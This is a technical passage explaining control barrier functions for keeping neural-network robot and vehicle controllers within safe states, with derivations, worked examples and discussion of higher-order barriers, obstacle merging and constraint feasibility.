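# Enforcing control barrier function conditions on neural network controllers

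## Background: barrier functions and why they constrain the control input linearly

A control barrier function helps keep a controlled machine inside a set of safe states. An engineer writes the safety requirement as a function h of the machine's state, positive where the state is safe and negative where it is unsafe, and derives from h an inequality that the control command must satisfy at every moment. Control theorists developed the method in its present form during the 2010s for applications including cars and walking robots. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it because it replaces a requirement on a whole future trajectory (the robot never touches the wall) with an inequality on the controller's next command. Engineers can build a neural network whose output satisfies such an inequality whatever its weights are.

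A neural network controller is a function that takes the state x of a system (positions, speeds, angles) and returns a control input u (forces, torques, steering commands). A training algorithm adjusts the network's many weights until a loss, a number that measures poor performance, is small on a sample of states. Adding a penalty to the loss wherever the output breaks a safety rule discourages unsafe commands but does not rule them out. The penalty is computed only at the sampled states, so a small value at the end of training is not evidence about any others. Even at the sampled states, the trained controller may break the rule slightly where this improves performance. Unsampled states are a bigger problem for controllers than for, say, image classifiers, because a controller's commands determine which states come next, and one bad output can carry the system into a region that the sample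 never covered.

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, give a small example of the failure. They trained networks to imitate a function of one variable whose values had to stay out of certain regions, using 50 labelled points from the interval [−1.2, 1.2], and then tested them at 401 points on [−2, 2]. Averaged over five runs, the largest violation was 3.16 for a plain network and 3.70 for one trained with a penalty, so the penalty did not reduce it. Their architecture, which corrects the network's output in a final step, had no violations. Two fifths of the test interval lay outside the training range, which makes this a hard test for a penalty. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, acknowledge that penalties can work well in practice but object that they provide no guarantee, especially when training data are scarce or the system meets an unusual case.

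Greater accuracy does not remove the problem either. Min and Azizan point out that a network can approximate a perfectly safe target function very closely and still break the constraint where the target only just satisfies it. Good controllers tend to operate in such places, since the shortest path around an obstacle grazes it.

### Control-affine systems and safe sets

Barrier-function methods mostly assume a control-affine system, one whose state changes according to

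dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

The vector f(x) is the drift, the velocity of the state when the input is zero. Each column of the matrix g(x) gives the direction in which one component of the input pushes the state. Both f and g can be nonlinear functions of x, but the input enters only through multiplication by g(x). Many models of cars, aircraft and robots have this form.

For example, the state of a car following another on a motorway consists of its own speed v, the speed v_L of the car in front (constant, for simplicity) and the gap D between them. The input u is the force from the engine or brakes, m is the car's mass, and F(v) is air and rolling resistance, which grows nonlinearly with speed. Then dv/dt = (u − F(v))/m and dD/dt = v_L − v.

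The safe set C contains the states with h(x) ≥ 0, and its boundary is where h(x) = 0. The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) uses h(x) = D − τv for car following, where D is the gap, v is the speed and τ is the smallest acceptable time gap in seconds. With τ = 1.8 s and a speed of 25 m/s, the gap must be at least 45 m.

Once a controller supplies u at every state, the system runs in closed loop, meaning that each input changes the state and the new state determines the next input. The safe set C is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts in C stays in C at all later times. In this literature, "safe" means forward invariant. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, use the same definition for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), but with the opposite sign convention,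 so their safe set is h ≤ 0. Forward invariance depends on both the system and its controller. For a system that has no controller yet, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, call a set control invariant if some controller could make it forward invariant.

### The CBF condition

Whether a trajectory can leave C depends on how h changes along it. By the chain rule,

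dh/dt = ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u,

where ∇h(x) is the gradient of h. The Lie derivative L_f h(x) = ∇h(x)·f(x) is an ordinary directional derivative: the rate at which h would change if the state moved with velocity f(x). L_g h(x) is a row of such derivatives, one for each column of g(x), and measures how strongly each component of the input raises or lowers h.

In 1942, Mitio Nagumo gave a condition for the solutions of a differential equation to remain in a given set. Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated his paper into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. For a set defined by h ≥ 0, where h is smooth and its gradient does not vanish on the boundary, the condition is that dh/dt ≥ 0 at every boundary point. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, built a verification method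 on a similar idea. Their barrier certificate is a function B that is positive on the unsafe states and zero or negative on the starting states, and whose rate of change is never positive where B = 0. Such a function proves that no trajectory from the starting states reaches the unsafe states, without requiring the trajectories to be computed.

A certificate checks a finished system. For choosing inputs, a condition on the boundary alone is awkward: it restricts nothing until the state has reached the edge, and a controller that obeys it may have to switch abruptly there. Some early definitions of a control barrier function required dh/dt ≥ 0 throughout the safe set, which is far too strict. A car with 15 m to spare could never give up any of it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, settled on a condition between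 these extremes, now known as the CBF condition:

L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The gain function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe set, α(h) is large and h may fall quickly. The permitted rate of fall shrinks as h does and reaches zero at the boundary, which is Nagumo's condition. Outside the safe set, where h is negative, the inequality requires h to rise. The function h is a control barrier function (CBF) if there is some α for which every state under consideration has at least one allowed input that satisfies the inequality.

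Requiring the CBF condition loses little generality. A converse theorem in the 2019 survey by Ames and colleagues states that if the safe set is closed and bounded, the gradient of h does not vanish on the set's boundary, and some controller makes the set forward invariant, then h satisfies the CBF condition on that set for some α. The theorem does not guarantee that the condition holds for the particular α an engineer has picked.

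### Linear in the input, whatever the dynamics

When the controller has to act, the state x is known, so f(x), g(x), h(x) and ∇h(x) are known too, however complicated those functions are. L_f h(x) and α(h(x)) are then numbers, and L_g h(x) is a row vector. Only u is unknown, and it appears to the first power, so the CBF condition is a linear inequality in u (strictly, an affine one, because it has a constant term). Its coefficients change with the state.

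For the car, L_f h = v_L − v + τF(v)/m and L_g h = −τ/m, and the condition rearranges to

u ≤ F(v) + (m/τ)(v_L − v + α(h)).

The resistance is nonlinear in v, and α may be nonlinear too, but the result is still just an upper limit on the force. Suppose the car travels at 25 m/s behind one travelling at 20 m/s, with τ = 1.8 s and α(h) = h in units of metres and seconds. At a gap of 60 m, where h = 15, the car may accelerate at up to 5.6 m/s². At 50 m, it may hold its speed but not increase it. At 45 m, it has to brake at 2.8 m/s² or more.

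With two or more input components the ceiling becomes a half-space: a flat surface cuts the space of inputs in two, and every input on one side of it is acceptable. Each further safety requirement contributes another half-space, and so does each limit on the motors or brakes, which engineers write as Pu ≤ q. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-by-Design Neural Network Controllers*, stack all of these into constraint rows

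A(x)u ≤ b(x), with A(x) = [−L_g h(x); P] and b(x) = [L_f h(x) + α(h(x)); q],

where the semicolon separates the upper block from the lower one. The minus sign is there because the CBF condition sets a minimum and the rows set maxima.

Linear constraints are useful because they make the set of acceptable inputs at any one state an intersection of half-spaces, which is always convex. The set of safe states is often not convex, since a straight line between two safe points can run through an obstacle. As long as some input is acceptable, every proposed input has exactly one nearest acceptable input, and a computer can find it quickly and reliably. If u entered the dynamics nonlinearly, the acceptable inputs could form a curved region or several separate pieces, and a nearest point could be hard to find or not unique.

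### Why the condition keeps the system safe

The proof is short when the gain is linear, α(h) = αh with a constant α > 0. Write h(t) for the value of h along a trajectory and suppose that dh/dt ≥ −αh at all times. Multiply h(t) by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt [e^(αt)h(t)] = e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh(t)) ≥ 0.

So e^(αt)h(t) never decreases, and it can never drop below its initial value h(0). Dividing by e^(αt) gives

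h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt).

If h(0) ≥ 0, the right-hand side stays non-negative, so the trajectory stays in C. For example, a car that starts with 5 m to spare and uses α = 1 per second still has at least about 0.25 m to spare after three seconds. The margin can approach zero but cannot become negative. If h(0) < 0, the shortfall must decay at least exponentially fast. Ames and colleagues stress in their survey that this is useful in practice, because the controller drives the system back towards the safe set if noise or a modelling error pushes it out.

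Unlike a proof using Nagumo's theorem, the argument needs no assumption about the gradient of h on the boundary. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) extends this kind of comparison to a much wider class of gain functions and discusses a simple case in which a boundary test gives the wrong result. Let h(x) = x³ and dx/dt = −1. At the boundary, x = 0, the rate of change dh/dt = −3x² is zero, so the test passes even though the state leaves the safe set. The CBF condition with a linear gain fails at every x between 0 and 3/α, so checking it reveals the problem well inside the safe set. The 2004 certificate in its boundary-only form also fails to exclude this example, but Prajna and Jadbabaie give a stricter form that excludes it by imposing the derivative condition at every state.

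The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The inequality has to hold for the true dh/dt, so f and g must describe the machine exactly. It also has to hold at every instant, but a computer updates the input only at intervals. Either sampling or model error can let the state leave the safe set even if every computed command satisfied the inequality. The trajectory has to start in the safe set. The closed-loop differential equation must have a well-defined solution. In the 2019 survey, the controller must be Lipschitz continuous for this reason, meaning that its output changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the state. Finally, h has to be a valid CBF for the real machine and its input limits.

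A function h can fail to be a valid CBF because the condition requires more than the actuators can deliver. Suppose the car approaches stationary traffic at 25 m/s. At a gap of 45 m, the CBF condition requires braking at about 14 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver. So h = D − τv is not a valid CBF there, even though braking at 8 m/s² would stop the car within 39 m. Validity can also fail where L_g h(x) = 0, because the input then drops out of the inequality and the drift alone must satisfy it. This happens at every state for a robot that takes forces as inputs if h depends only on position, so engineers use higher-order barriers in that case.

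### The CBF-QP as a safety filter

Often a controller k(x) already exists. Such a nominal controller pursues the task without regard to the safety constraints, as a simple cruise control does when it holds a set speed whatever is in front. The standard way to make it safe is to solve a small optimisation problem at each time step:

minimise ‖u − k(x)‖² over u, subject to A(x)u ≤ b(x).

This problem, called the CBF-QP, is a quadratic program, meaning that its objective is quadratic and its constraints are linear. If k(x) already satisfies the constraints, the solution is k(x). Otherwise, it is the acceptable input nearest to k(x). For the car, the solution is the smaller of the requested force and the ceiling, as long as the brakes can deliver it. Control engineers call this kind of add-on a safety filter. Solving the CBF-QP takes little computation. By 2016, according to Ames and colleagues,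 related quadratic programs had controlled a human-sized walking robot and scale-model cars at 200 to 1,000 updates per second.

Barrier-based filters have since flown on full-size aircraft. Singletary and colleagues installed one between the human pilot and the flight controls of a modified F-16, and flew fourteen test scenarios in five flights with limits on g-force, altitude and position. The aircraft stayed within the limits in every test, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them, though the flights were a demonstration rather than a statistical test. The filter blended the pilot's command with a prepared backup manoeuvre, in a proportion that depended on how close the aircraft was to the edge of its safe region. This took the place of a quadratic program and avoided computing the gradient of a complicated barrier function. A filter of this type works the same way whether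 the proposed command comes from a pilot or a neural network.

Min and Azizan observe that the CBF-QP only stays close to the nominal controller at the current state and cannot optimise objectives over a whole trajectory, such as fuel or travel time. Kushwaha and Biron list two open problems for reinforcement learning under such a filter: states where no input satisfies the constraints, and deadlock, where the system stays safe but stops making progress on its task.

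In quadratic programs, a hard constraint is one that the solution must satisfy, and a soft constraint is one that it may violate with a penalty. The 2016 paper by Ames and colleagues combines both: the CBF condition is hard, while the requirement to approach a target state, such as a set speed, is soft and is relaxed when the two conflict. Neural-network researchers use the terms slightly differently, calling a penalty in the training loss a soft constraint and a condition that the network's output satisfies by construction, for every setting of the weights, a hard constraint. A designer can impose a hard constraint by adding an enforcement layer, a last step that maps any proposed input to one that satisfies the rows. The CBF-QP can serve as this layer. The usual measure of failure is the constraint violation max(0, A(x)u − b(x)), computed for each row. Under a hard constraint it is zero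 at every state, including states far from the training data. However, the theorem that Zhao and colleagues prove for CAffNet assumes that the rows are feasible at every state, meaning that at least one input satisfies all of them together. Where the rows conflict, as they do for the car bearing down on stationary traffic, no architecture can satisfy them all.

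## Building the constraint rows from a safety requirement

To turn a safety requirement into a constraint row, a designer chooses a function h that is non-negative where the state is safe, differentiates it along the dynamics, checks that the input u appears in the derivative, chooses a gain function α, and rearranges the CBF condition so that a row vector times u is at most some number. Stacking the rows for all the requirements gives A(x)u ≤ b(x). The hardest parts are choosing h and getting u to appear in the derivative.

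### One row from start to finish

Suppose a robot moves in the plane and its input is its velocity, so dx/dt = u. Control engineers call this system a single integrator. The robot is at x = (−2, 0) and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Distances are in metres and times are in seconds.

The function h(x) = |x|² − 1 is zero on the edge of the disc and positive outside it. At (−2, 0) it equals 3. Its gradient is 2x = (−4, 0), and there is no drift, so dh/dt = −4u₁. The input appears, and it does so at every safe state, because the gradient vanishes only at the disc's centre. With α(h) = h, the CBF condition is −4u₁ ≥ −3, which rearranges to the row

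4u₁ ≤ 3.

The robot may approach the disc at up to 0.75 m/s, and the row does not restrict sideways motion or retreat. A command of (1, 0), straight at the disc at 1 m/s, exceeds this limit by 0.25 m/s. The row multiplies the excess by its coefficient of 4, which gives a constraint violation of 4 − 3 = 1. Violations from two experiments are therefore comparable only if the rows have the same scaling.

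Other functions describe the same safe set. With the plain distance to the disc, h(x) = |x| − 1, the same α gives u₁ ≤ 1 instead of u₁ ≤ 0.75. At a distance ρ from the centre, the squared version limits the approach speed to (ρ² − 1)/(2ρ) and the plain version limits it to ρ − 1, which is larger everywhere outside the disc. Both versions are safe, but a designer who rewrites h and keeps the same α has in effect changed the gain.

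If the obstacle moves, h depends on time as well as the state, so its rate of change gains a term ∂h/∂t. A disc moving towards the robot at 0.5 m/s tightens the row to 4u₁ ≤ 1.

### Stacking state bounds and actuator limits

Zhao and colleagues tested their safe-by-design controllers on a single integrator whose position (p_x, p_y) had to stay within −5 ≤ p_x ≤ 1 and −4 ≤ p_y ≤ 2, with each velocity component, u₁ and u₂, between −1 and 1. A bound on the state needs a barrier. For p_x ≤ 1, the barrier is h = 1 − p_x, whose rate of change is −u₁, so the row is u₁ ≤ α(1 − p_x). Actuator limits, here the velocity bounds, need no barrier because they are already linear inequalities in u. Adding the four position limits and four velocity limits to the disc example gives nine rows.

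| Requirement | h at (−2, 0) | Rows at (−2, 0), with α(h) = h |
|---|---|---|
| Stay out of the disc | 3 | 4u₁ ≤ 3 |
| p_x ≤ 1 | 3 | u₁ ≤ 3 |
| p_x ≥ −5 | 3 | −u₁ ≤ 3 |
| p_y ≤ 2 | 2 | u₂ ≤ 2 |
| p_y ≥ −4 | 4 | −u₂ ≤ 4 |
| −1 ≤ u₁ ≤ 1 | no barrier | u₁ ≤ 1 and −u₁ ≤ 1 |
| −1 ≤ u₂ ≤ 1 | no barrier | u₂ ≤ 1 and −u₂ ≤ 1 |

The acceptable inputs form the rectangle −1 ≤ u₁ ≤ 0.75, −1 ≤ u₂ ≤ 1. The four position bounds have no effect at this state. With this gain, they restrict the input only within a metre of the arena's border, where they slow the robot as it approaches.

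### When the input is missing from the derivative

Now suppose the robot's input u is its acceleration, so the state consists of the position p and the velocity v, with dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u. The same barrier h = |p|² − 1 changes at the rate 2p·v, which does not contain u, so L_g h is zero at every state and the CBF condition gives no constraint row for u.

The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate h before u appears. It is 1 for the velocity-controlled robot and 2 for the acceleration-controlled robot. *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (Gessow, Ong and colleagues, 2026) states the definition with Lie derivatives: h has relative degree r at x if L_g L_f^k h(x) = 0 for every k from 0 to r − 2, and L_g L_f^(r−1) h(x) ≠ 0.

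*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) illustrates the problem using a car that must stay at least a fixed distance δ behind another. The barrier D − δ changes at the rate v_L − v, which does not contain the engine force, so the barrier has relative degree two. The time-gap barrier D − τv from the motorway example has relative degree one because it includes the car's speed.

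Their remedy is to build a chain of functions. For relative degree two, the chain is

ψ₀ = h, ψ₁ = dψ₀/dt + α₁(ψ₀),

and the controller enforces dψ₁/dt ≥ −α₂(ψ₁), which does contain u. A function h for which this is always possible is a higher-order CBF. The safety proof applies the usual comparison argument twice. The enforced inequality keeps ψ₁ non-negative. By the definition of ψ₁, this means that dh/dt ≥ −α₁(h), which in turn keeps h non-negative. For a higher relative degree the chain is longer.

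For the disc with α₁(h) = h, the new function at p = (−2, 0) is ψ₁ = 3 − 4v₁. Requiring ψ₁ ≥ 0 gives 4v₁ ≤ 3, which is the old row with the velocity in place of the command. Velocity is part of the second robot's state, so this inequality limits the states that robot may be in, whereas the old row limited the first robot's commands. If the second robot is moving towards the disc at 0.5 m/s, then ψ₁ = 1. With α₂(ψ₁) = ψ₁, the row on its acceleration is 4u₁ ≤ −0.5, so it must already be braking at 0.125 m/s² or more.

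The time-gap rule for cars comes from such a chain. With h = D, the gap to stationary traffic, and α₁(h) = kh, we get ψ₁ = −v + kD = k(D − v/k), which is k times the time-gap barrier with τ = 1/k.

The extra link adds a condition on the starting state. Gessow and colleagues stress that forward invariance holds only on the set where every function in the chain is non-negative. A robot at (−2, 0) moving towards the disc at 1 m/s is a metre from the edge, but ψ₁ = −1, so the guarantee does not cover it. Xiao and Belta note that if h is positive at the start, a steeper α₁ can bring the starting state into the set. For this robot, α₁(h) = κh with κ ≥ 4/3 is enough. No gain helps a robot that is already on the edge and moving inwards. A larger gain also delays braking, so the robot may then need to brake harder than its actuators allow.

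The method does not always work. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) describes a system for which no barrier function both keeps the output within the desired margin and meets the higher-order definition.

Another way to get u into the derivative is to include velocity in h from the start. *Dynamic Collision Avoidance Using Velocity Obstacle-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does this for acceleration-controlled robots to avoid higher-order barriers. The related collision-cone barrier keeps the robot's velocity relative to the obstacle out of the cone of directions that lead to collision. *SC3BF* (2026), which extends the idea, gives the cone's half-angle as arcsin(r/ρ) for an obstacle of radius r at distance ρ. For the unit disc seen from (−2, 0), that is 30°. From that point, the cone barrier forbids every heading within 30° of the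 disc's centre at any speed, whereas the chain above allows a slow approach. *Beyond Collision Cones* (2025) calls this behaviour extremely conservative and adds that the problem has no solution if the initial velocity lies inside the cone.

### The two obstacle rows of HardNet's unicycle

Min and Azizan use a higher-order barrier in their control experiment. Their robot is a unicycle, a vehicle that drives forwards and turns but cannot slide sideways. Its state consists of the position (x_p, y_p) of the midpoint between the wheels, the heading θ, the speed v and the turn rate w. The inputs are the linear acceleration a_lin and the angular acceleration a_ang. The robot must avoid two ellipses. For an ellipse with centre (c_x, c_y) and radii r_x and r_y, they start from

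h_ellipse = ((p₁ − c_x)/r_x)² + ((p₂ − c_y)/r_y)² − 1,

where p = (x_p + l cos θ, y_p + l sin θ) is the centre of the robot's body, a distance l from the wheel axis.

Let e = (cos θ, sin θ) be the unit vector pointing forwards and n = (−sin θ, cos θ) the one pointing left. The body centre moves with velocity dp/dt = v e + l w n. Neither acceleration appears in it, so neither appears in dh_ellipse/dt. Min and Azizan therefore take

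h = dh_ellipse/dt + κh_ellipse, with κ > 0,

as the barrier. The start has to satisfy h ≥ 0 as well as lie outside the ellipse. In their experiment every run begins at rest, so dh_ellipse/dt = 0 and h = κh_ellipse, which is positive wherever the robot is outside. Once it is moving, h ≥ 0 is a separate requirement, and a controller can break it without touching an obstacle, as some of the baselines in their test did.

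Differentiating once more brings in the inputs:

d²p/dt² = (a_lin − l w²) e + (l a_ang + v w) n.

Write G for the gradient of h_ellipse with respect to p, whose components are 2(p₁ − c_x)/r_x² and 2(p₂ − c_y)/r_y². The CBF condition for h then becomes the row

−(G·e) a_lin − l(G·n) a_ang ≤ s + α(h),

where s collects the terms that depend only on the current state:

s = 2(dp₁/dt)²/r_x² + 2(dp₂/dt)²/r_y² − l w² G·e + v w G·n + κ G·(dp/dt).

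The offset l must be nonzero. If l were 0, the coefficient of a_ang would also be zero, and the rows could restrict the robot's forward acceleration but not its turning.

With two obstacles, A(x) has two rows, built from gradients G₁ and G₂. The determinant of this 2 × 2 matrix works out as

det A(x) = l (G₁ₓG₂ᵧ − G₁ᵧG₂ₓ).

The heading and the speeds cancel. For l ≠ 0, the rows are linearly dependent exactly where the two gradients are parallel or one of them is zero. A gradient is zero only at its obstacle's centre. Around a circle, the gradient points away from the centre, so for two circles the rows are linearly dependent at every point on the straight line through both centres. For ellipses of different proportions, these points generally form a hyperbola through both centres.

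The single integrator gives an example of dependent rows. With the robot at (−2, 0), a second unit disc at (3, 0), behind the first, adds the row 10u₁ ≤ 24, which is redundant because 4u₁ ≤ 3 already implies it. If the second disc is at (−5, 0) instead, the robot stands between the two discs. The new row is then −6u₁ ≤ 8, and together the rows confine u₁ to the interval from −1.33 to 0.75. In general, parallel gradients make one row redundant if they point the same way and confine the control to a strip if they point in opposite ways. The strip is empty if the two limits conflict.

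HardNet's closed-form correction assumes that the rows of A(x) are linearly independent. A robot driving through the gap between two round obstacles must cross the line where the rows are dependent. The robot is unlikely to be exactly on that line when the computer updates the input, but close to it the rows are nearly parallel, so the matrix that the formula inverts is nearly singular.

### Obstacles with corners

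The obstacles in the CAffNet control experiment are three convex polygons with five or six edges each. For edge i, Zhao and colleagues use the function h_i(p) = a_i·p − b_i, where a_i is the edge's outward unit normal. This function gives the signed distance from the line through the edge to p, which is positive on the outer side. The robot is clear of the polygon if at least one h_i is non-negative.

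A position p is outside a box if it is beyond at least one edge, so the safety condition is max h_i(p) ≥ 0. Stacking one row for each edge would be wrong because all the rows would have to hold at once, and no position is both to the left and to the right of the box. The maximum has no gradient where two edges tie for the largest value, which happens along a line running outwards from each corner.

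Molnar and Ames (2023), in *Composing Control Barrier Functions for Complex Safety Specifications*, replace the maximum with a smooth log-sum-exp formula, which Zhao and colleagues adopt. For a polygon with m edges,

h(p) = (1/κ) ln(e^(κh₁) + … + e^(κh_m)) − (ln m)/κ.

Here κ is a smoothing parameter, unrelated to the κ in HardNet's barrier, and Zhao and colleagues set it to 10. The sum lies between its largest term and m times that term. Without the last term of the formula, therefore, h would exceed the true maximum by up to (ln m)/κ, and some points just inside the obstacle would count as safe. Subtracting the buffer (ln m)/κ reverses the direction of the error:

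max h_i − (ln m)/κ ≤ h ≤ max h_i.

Now h ≥ 0 guarantees that the robot is outside the obstacle, but a strip of free space around each obstacle also counts as unsafe. Beside the middle of a long edge, the strip is about 0.16 m wide for a five-sided polygon and 0.18 m for a six-sided one. At a corner, where two terms of the sum are equally large, these widths narrow to roughly 0.09 m and 0.11 m, measured from either edge line. If two obstacles face each other across a gap narrower than about a third of a metre, the whole gap counts as unsafe.

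A larger κ makes the strip thinner, but the gradient changes direction more sharply at the corners. In Molnar and Ames's simulation, the control input jumps in the limit of infinite κ, and they warn that large exponents can cause numerical problems. They also suggest replacing ln m with ln 2 for a rectangle, because only two edges meet at a corner. The other edges still add slightly to the sum there, so the smaller buffer is not strictly conservative. For a square one metre wide with κ = 10, the error at the corner is a few thousandths of a millimetre.

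The gradient of the smooth h is a weighted average of the edge directions a_i. The weights are proportional to e^(κh_i), so the edge that the robot is furthest outside dominates. Both papers by Zhao and colleagues print the weights as e^(κ(h_i − h)). These weights add up to one in Molnar and Ames's formula without the buffer, but to m when h includes the buffer, so an implementation has to divide them by m. Using the printed weights without dividing would be equivalent to dividing α by m, which is over-cautious in the safe set rather than dangerous.

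Molnar and Ames caution that a merged function is not always a valid CBF, and Zhao and colleagues assume that theirs is. The assumption holds throughout the safe set for one convex polygonal obstacle and a single integrator without input limits. The log-sum-exp of linear functions is convex, so its gradient can be zero only at its minimum, which lies inside the obstacle, where h is negative.

Requirements that must all hold can be combined in the same function. Molnar and Ames merge three rectangular obstacles, with twelve edge functions in all, into one barrier, which needs only one row. Zhao and colleagues keep a row for each obstacle, which avoids a further approximation but gives the enforcement layer more rows. *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) handles "at least one of these" requirements for the exact safe set, without losing a strip of it, using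 only the original number of constraints.

### A unicycle steered by speed and turn rate

The robot in the CAffNet experiment is also a unicycle, but its inputs are the speed v and the turn rate ω themselves. The position changes at the rate v e, and the heading at the rate ω. For any barrier h(p) that depends on position alone,

dh/dt = (∇h·e) v + 0·ω,

so the row is −(∇h·e) v ≤ α(h), and the coefficient of the turn rate is zero at every state. With the unit disc and the robot at (−2, 0), the row is 4v ≤ 3 when the robot faces the disc. It loosens to 2v ≤ 3 when the robot has turned 60° away, and at 90° it reads 0 ≤ 3 and restricts nothing. The row can slow the robot down but can never make it turn. All the steering around an obstacle has to come from the nominal controller or the network correction.

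Zhao and colleagues stack thirteen rows for these two inputs: three for the obstacles, six for the upper and lower bounds on position and heading, and four for the actuator limits −0.01 ≤ v ≤ 1 m/s and −0.5 ≤ ω ≤ 0.5 rad/s. The obstacle rows and the four position bounds involve only v, and the two heading bounds involve only ω. The seven position-based rows are therefore multiples of one another at every state, so the constraint matrix cannot have full row rank. Because every row limits a single input, the acceptable inputs always form a rectangle, an interval of speeds combined with an interval of turn rates. In HardNet's experiment, by contrast, the rows generally involve both inputs, so more turning can compensate for less braking.

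Differentiating a second time, as for the acceleration-controlled robot, does not help here because the second derivative of h contains the term v ω (∇h·n). This term multiplies the two inputs, so the constraint is no longer linear in u. *Obstacle Avoidance for Unicycle-Modelled Mobile Robots with Time-varying Control Barrier Functions* (2023) identifies this coupling as the problem with using higher-order barriers on such robots, and instead changes the barrier's reference point so that both inputs appear in the first derivative.

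The calculation is the same as for HardNet's offset l. If the barrier tracks a point a distance l ahead of the wheel axis, that point moves with velocity v e + l ω n, and the row becomes

−(∇h·e) v − l(∇h·n) ω ≤ α(h).

If this point is at (−2, 0), the robot's heading is 60° to the left of the disc, and l = 0.1 m, the row is 2v − 0.35ω ≤ 3. Turning further away from the disc therefore raises the permitted speed, but only slightly because the offset l is short. The barrier protects only the chosen point, so the designer has to enlarge the obstacle enough to account for the rest of the robot's body.

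For robots with a polygonal body, *Control Barrier Functions via Minkowski Operations for Safe Navigation among Polytopic Sets* (2025) brings in the turn rate differently. The region that the robot's reference point must avoid changes with the robot's heading, so h depends on heading as well as position, and the turn rate appears in the first derivative of h. The unicycle's other input in that paper is acceleration. Because h does not depend on speed, the coefficient of acceleration in the row is zero, so the row can make the robot turn but cannot make it brake.

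## Keeping the constraints feasible and choosing the gain

Every enforcement layer assumes that some input satisfies all the constraint rows at once. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that when no such input exists, the CBF-QP has no solution and the filter returns no input. The machine still needs a command, so an engineer has to rule this situation out in advance or decide what the controller does when it happens. The gain function α matters here because it sets how early the rows start to restrict the input.

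### Rows that no input satisfies together

*Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (Agrawal and Panagou, 2021) gives a one-dimensional example. The system is dx/dt = x + u with −1 ≤ u ≤ 1, and the safe states are x ≤ 2, so h = 2 − x. Without the input limit, h is a valid CBF, because a sufficiently negative u can always decrease x. With the limit, x grows at a rate of at least 1 at x = 2 for every allowed u. No choice of α helps there, because α(0) = 0.

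The problem starts well before the boundary at x = 2, because at any x above 1, even u = −1 leaves x growing, and the state will eventually pass 2. With α(h) = h, however, the CBF condition is u ≤ 2 − 2x, which an allowed input can satisfy up to x = 1.5. Between 1 and 1.5, the constraints are therefore feasible even though no controller can keep the system safe. From x = 1.2 with u = −1, the condition becomes infeasible after 0.9 s and the state leaves the safe set after 1.6 s. *Safety-Critical Control using Optimal-decay Control Barrier Function with Guaranteed Point-wise Feasibility* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes point-wise feasibility, at a single state, from persistent feasibility, along the whole trajectory.

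Two barriers can also conflict. Take the velocity-controlled robot at (−2, 0), between unit discs centred at the origin and at (−5, 0). Suppose each velocity component can reach 1.5 m/s in either direction and both discs approach the robot at 1.2 m/s. The robot can outrun either disc, so each barrier is valid alone. With α(h) = h, the rows are

4u₁ ≤ −1.8 and −6u₁ ≤ 0.8.

The disc at the origin requires u₁ ≤ −0.45, and the other disc requires u₁ ≥ −0.13. No velocity satisfies both because the gain is too small, even though the robot could escape by moving sideways at 1.5 m/s. With α(h) = 2h, the right-hand sides become 1.2 and 8.8, and the sideways command satisfies both constraints.

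*Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) gives an example of barriers that each respect the input limits but are not jointly feasible. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) notes that the same problem can arise when a controller must enforce one constraint on the state and another on the input.

*Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) uses an exact test for such conflicts. The test adds the rows after multiplying them by non-negative weights that make the coefficients of u cancel. The rows are feasible if and only if the combined right-hand side is non-negative for every such choice of weights. For the two discs, weights of 3 and 2 give 0 ≤ −3.8, which is false. For the arena walls −5 ≤ p_x ≤ 1 with α(h) = ch, adding the two rows gives 0 ≤ 6c,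 which is true for every positive c. Cohen and colleagues extend this second calculation to upper and lower limits on several quantities at once, provided the inputs can steer those quantities independently, but their result does not cover input limits.

### What the gain does

With α(h) = ch, a velocity-controlled robot heading straight for a wall may approach at a speed of up to c times its distance from the wall. If c = 0.1 per second, the limit one metre away is 0.1 m/s, so the robot stays far from the wall for a long time. If c = 10 per second, a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s is not restricted until it is 10 cm away, and then it has to start slowing at 10 m/s². Increasing the gain c therefore makes the controller less conservative but allows later and sharper reactions.

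If a machine has weak brakes, the same gain can be too small at one speed and too large at another. Zeng and colleagues simulated a car following another that travels at 16 m/s, with the 1.8 s time-gap barrier from the motorway example, braking force limited to a quarter of the car's weight, and α(h) = 0.5h. With their parameters, the CBF condition at 30 m/s is feasible only if h is at least 18.4 m, although immediate full braking would preserve the time gap from about 16 m, so the filter can fail while the car can still recover. At 32 m/s the condition is feasible down to h = 22 m, but full braking needs about 24 m to preserve the gap, so the filter can still find a solution when recovery is already impossible.

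At a given state, the smallest workable gain is easy to compute. Zeng and colleagues show that α(h(x)) must be at least the minimum of −L_f h(x) − L_g h(x)u over the allowed inputs. This expression is linear in u, so for a bounded polytope of inputs, checking the corners is enough. The calculation guarantees feasibility only at that state.

### Shrinking the safe set to fit the actuators

The most direct remedy is to give up the states that the actuators cannot keep safe. Agrawal and Panagou look for an inner safe set, a subset of the safe set that some controller can hold within the input limits. They define a new function

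b₁(x) = min over allowed u of [L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α₀(h(x))],

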